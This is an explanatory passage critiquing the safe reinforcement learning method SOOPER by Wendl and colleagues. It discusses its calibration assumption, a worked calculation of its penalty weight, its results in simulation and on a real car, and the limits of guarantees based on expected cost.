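The ensemble has to estimate the cost of the fallback policy, which stays fixed during training. This reduces the selection problem described in the section on optimisation but does not eliminate it, because the new policy still determines the states from which the fallback policy would have to take over. The new policy can gain reward by reaching states where $Q$ underestimates the fallback policy's cost.

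Wendl and colleagues prove that the expected cost stays within the limit in every episode, with high probability. The proof requires normally distributed noise, smooth dynamics with known bounds, and a fallback policy that meets the limit under every model considered plausible at the start. It also requires calibration, meaning that a known factor $\beta$ exists such that

$$|f^*(s,a)-\mu(s,a)|\le\beta\,\sigma(s,a)$$

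for every state and action, where $\mu$ is the average prediction. The state with the largest ratio of error to disagreement therefore determines $\beta$. If the members agree to within 0.01 metres per second somewhere but are all wrong by 0.5, $\beta$ has to be at least 50. If they agree exactly and are wrong, no value is large enough.

Wendl and colleagues say that recalibration after training can achieve calibration in practice, citing Kuleshov and colleagues (2018). But held-out data can only show that the inequality holds for most of the recorded states, while the theorem requires it to hold for all states, including those that only a future policy will visit.

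The penalty weight in the theorem is also too large for practical use. It is

$$\lambda=\bar C\,\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\cdot\frac{(1+\sqrt{d_x})\,\beta}{\sigma_w},$$

where $\bar C$ is at least the highest cost per step, $d_x$ is the number of state variables and $\sigma_w$ is the standard deviation of the noise. With $\bar C=1$, $\gamma=0.99$, four state variables, $\beta=2$ and noise of 0.1, $\lambda$ is 5,940. A disagreement of only 0.001 at every step would then add 594 to the estimated cost, and with a limit of 25 the new policy would never get control. In a test on a cart-pole task, Wendl and colleagues varied $\lambda$ directly. Higher values kept the cost within the limit consistently, while lower ones earned more reward.

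In five simulated tasks where the dynamics differed from those used to train the fallback policy, SOOPER met the cost limit throughout training. Its final reward matched or exceeded that of every other method that met the limit. It remained safe when Wendl and colleagues disturbed the actions by up to 25% of their maximum value. It also worked with camera images as input and with a fallback policy trained on two million recorded transitions. On a real remote-controlled car that had to drive around three obstacles, SOOPER roughly doubled the fallback policy's reward and stayed within the limit in all five runs.

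Unless they state otherwise, Wendl and colleagues measured costs as averages over 128 episodes, so most of these results concern expected cost. An average can hide the fact that a fallback policy is risky from some states. Suppose the robot has incurred a cost of 12, and from its current state the fallback policy has a 10% chance of a crash that costs 100. The expected further cost is 10, and a penalty of 2 brings the total to 24. This is below a limit of 25, so the new policy remains in control. If the fallback policy took over then, one episode in ten would end with a cost of 112.
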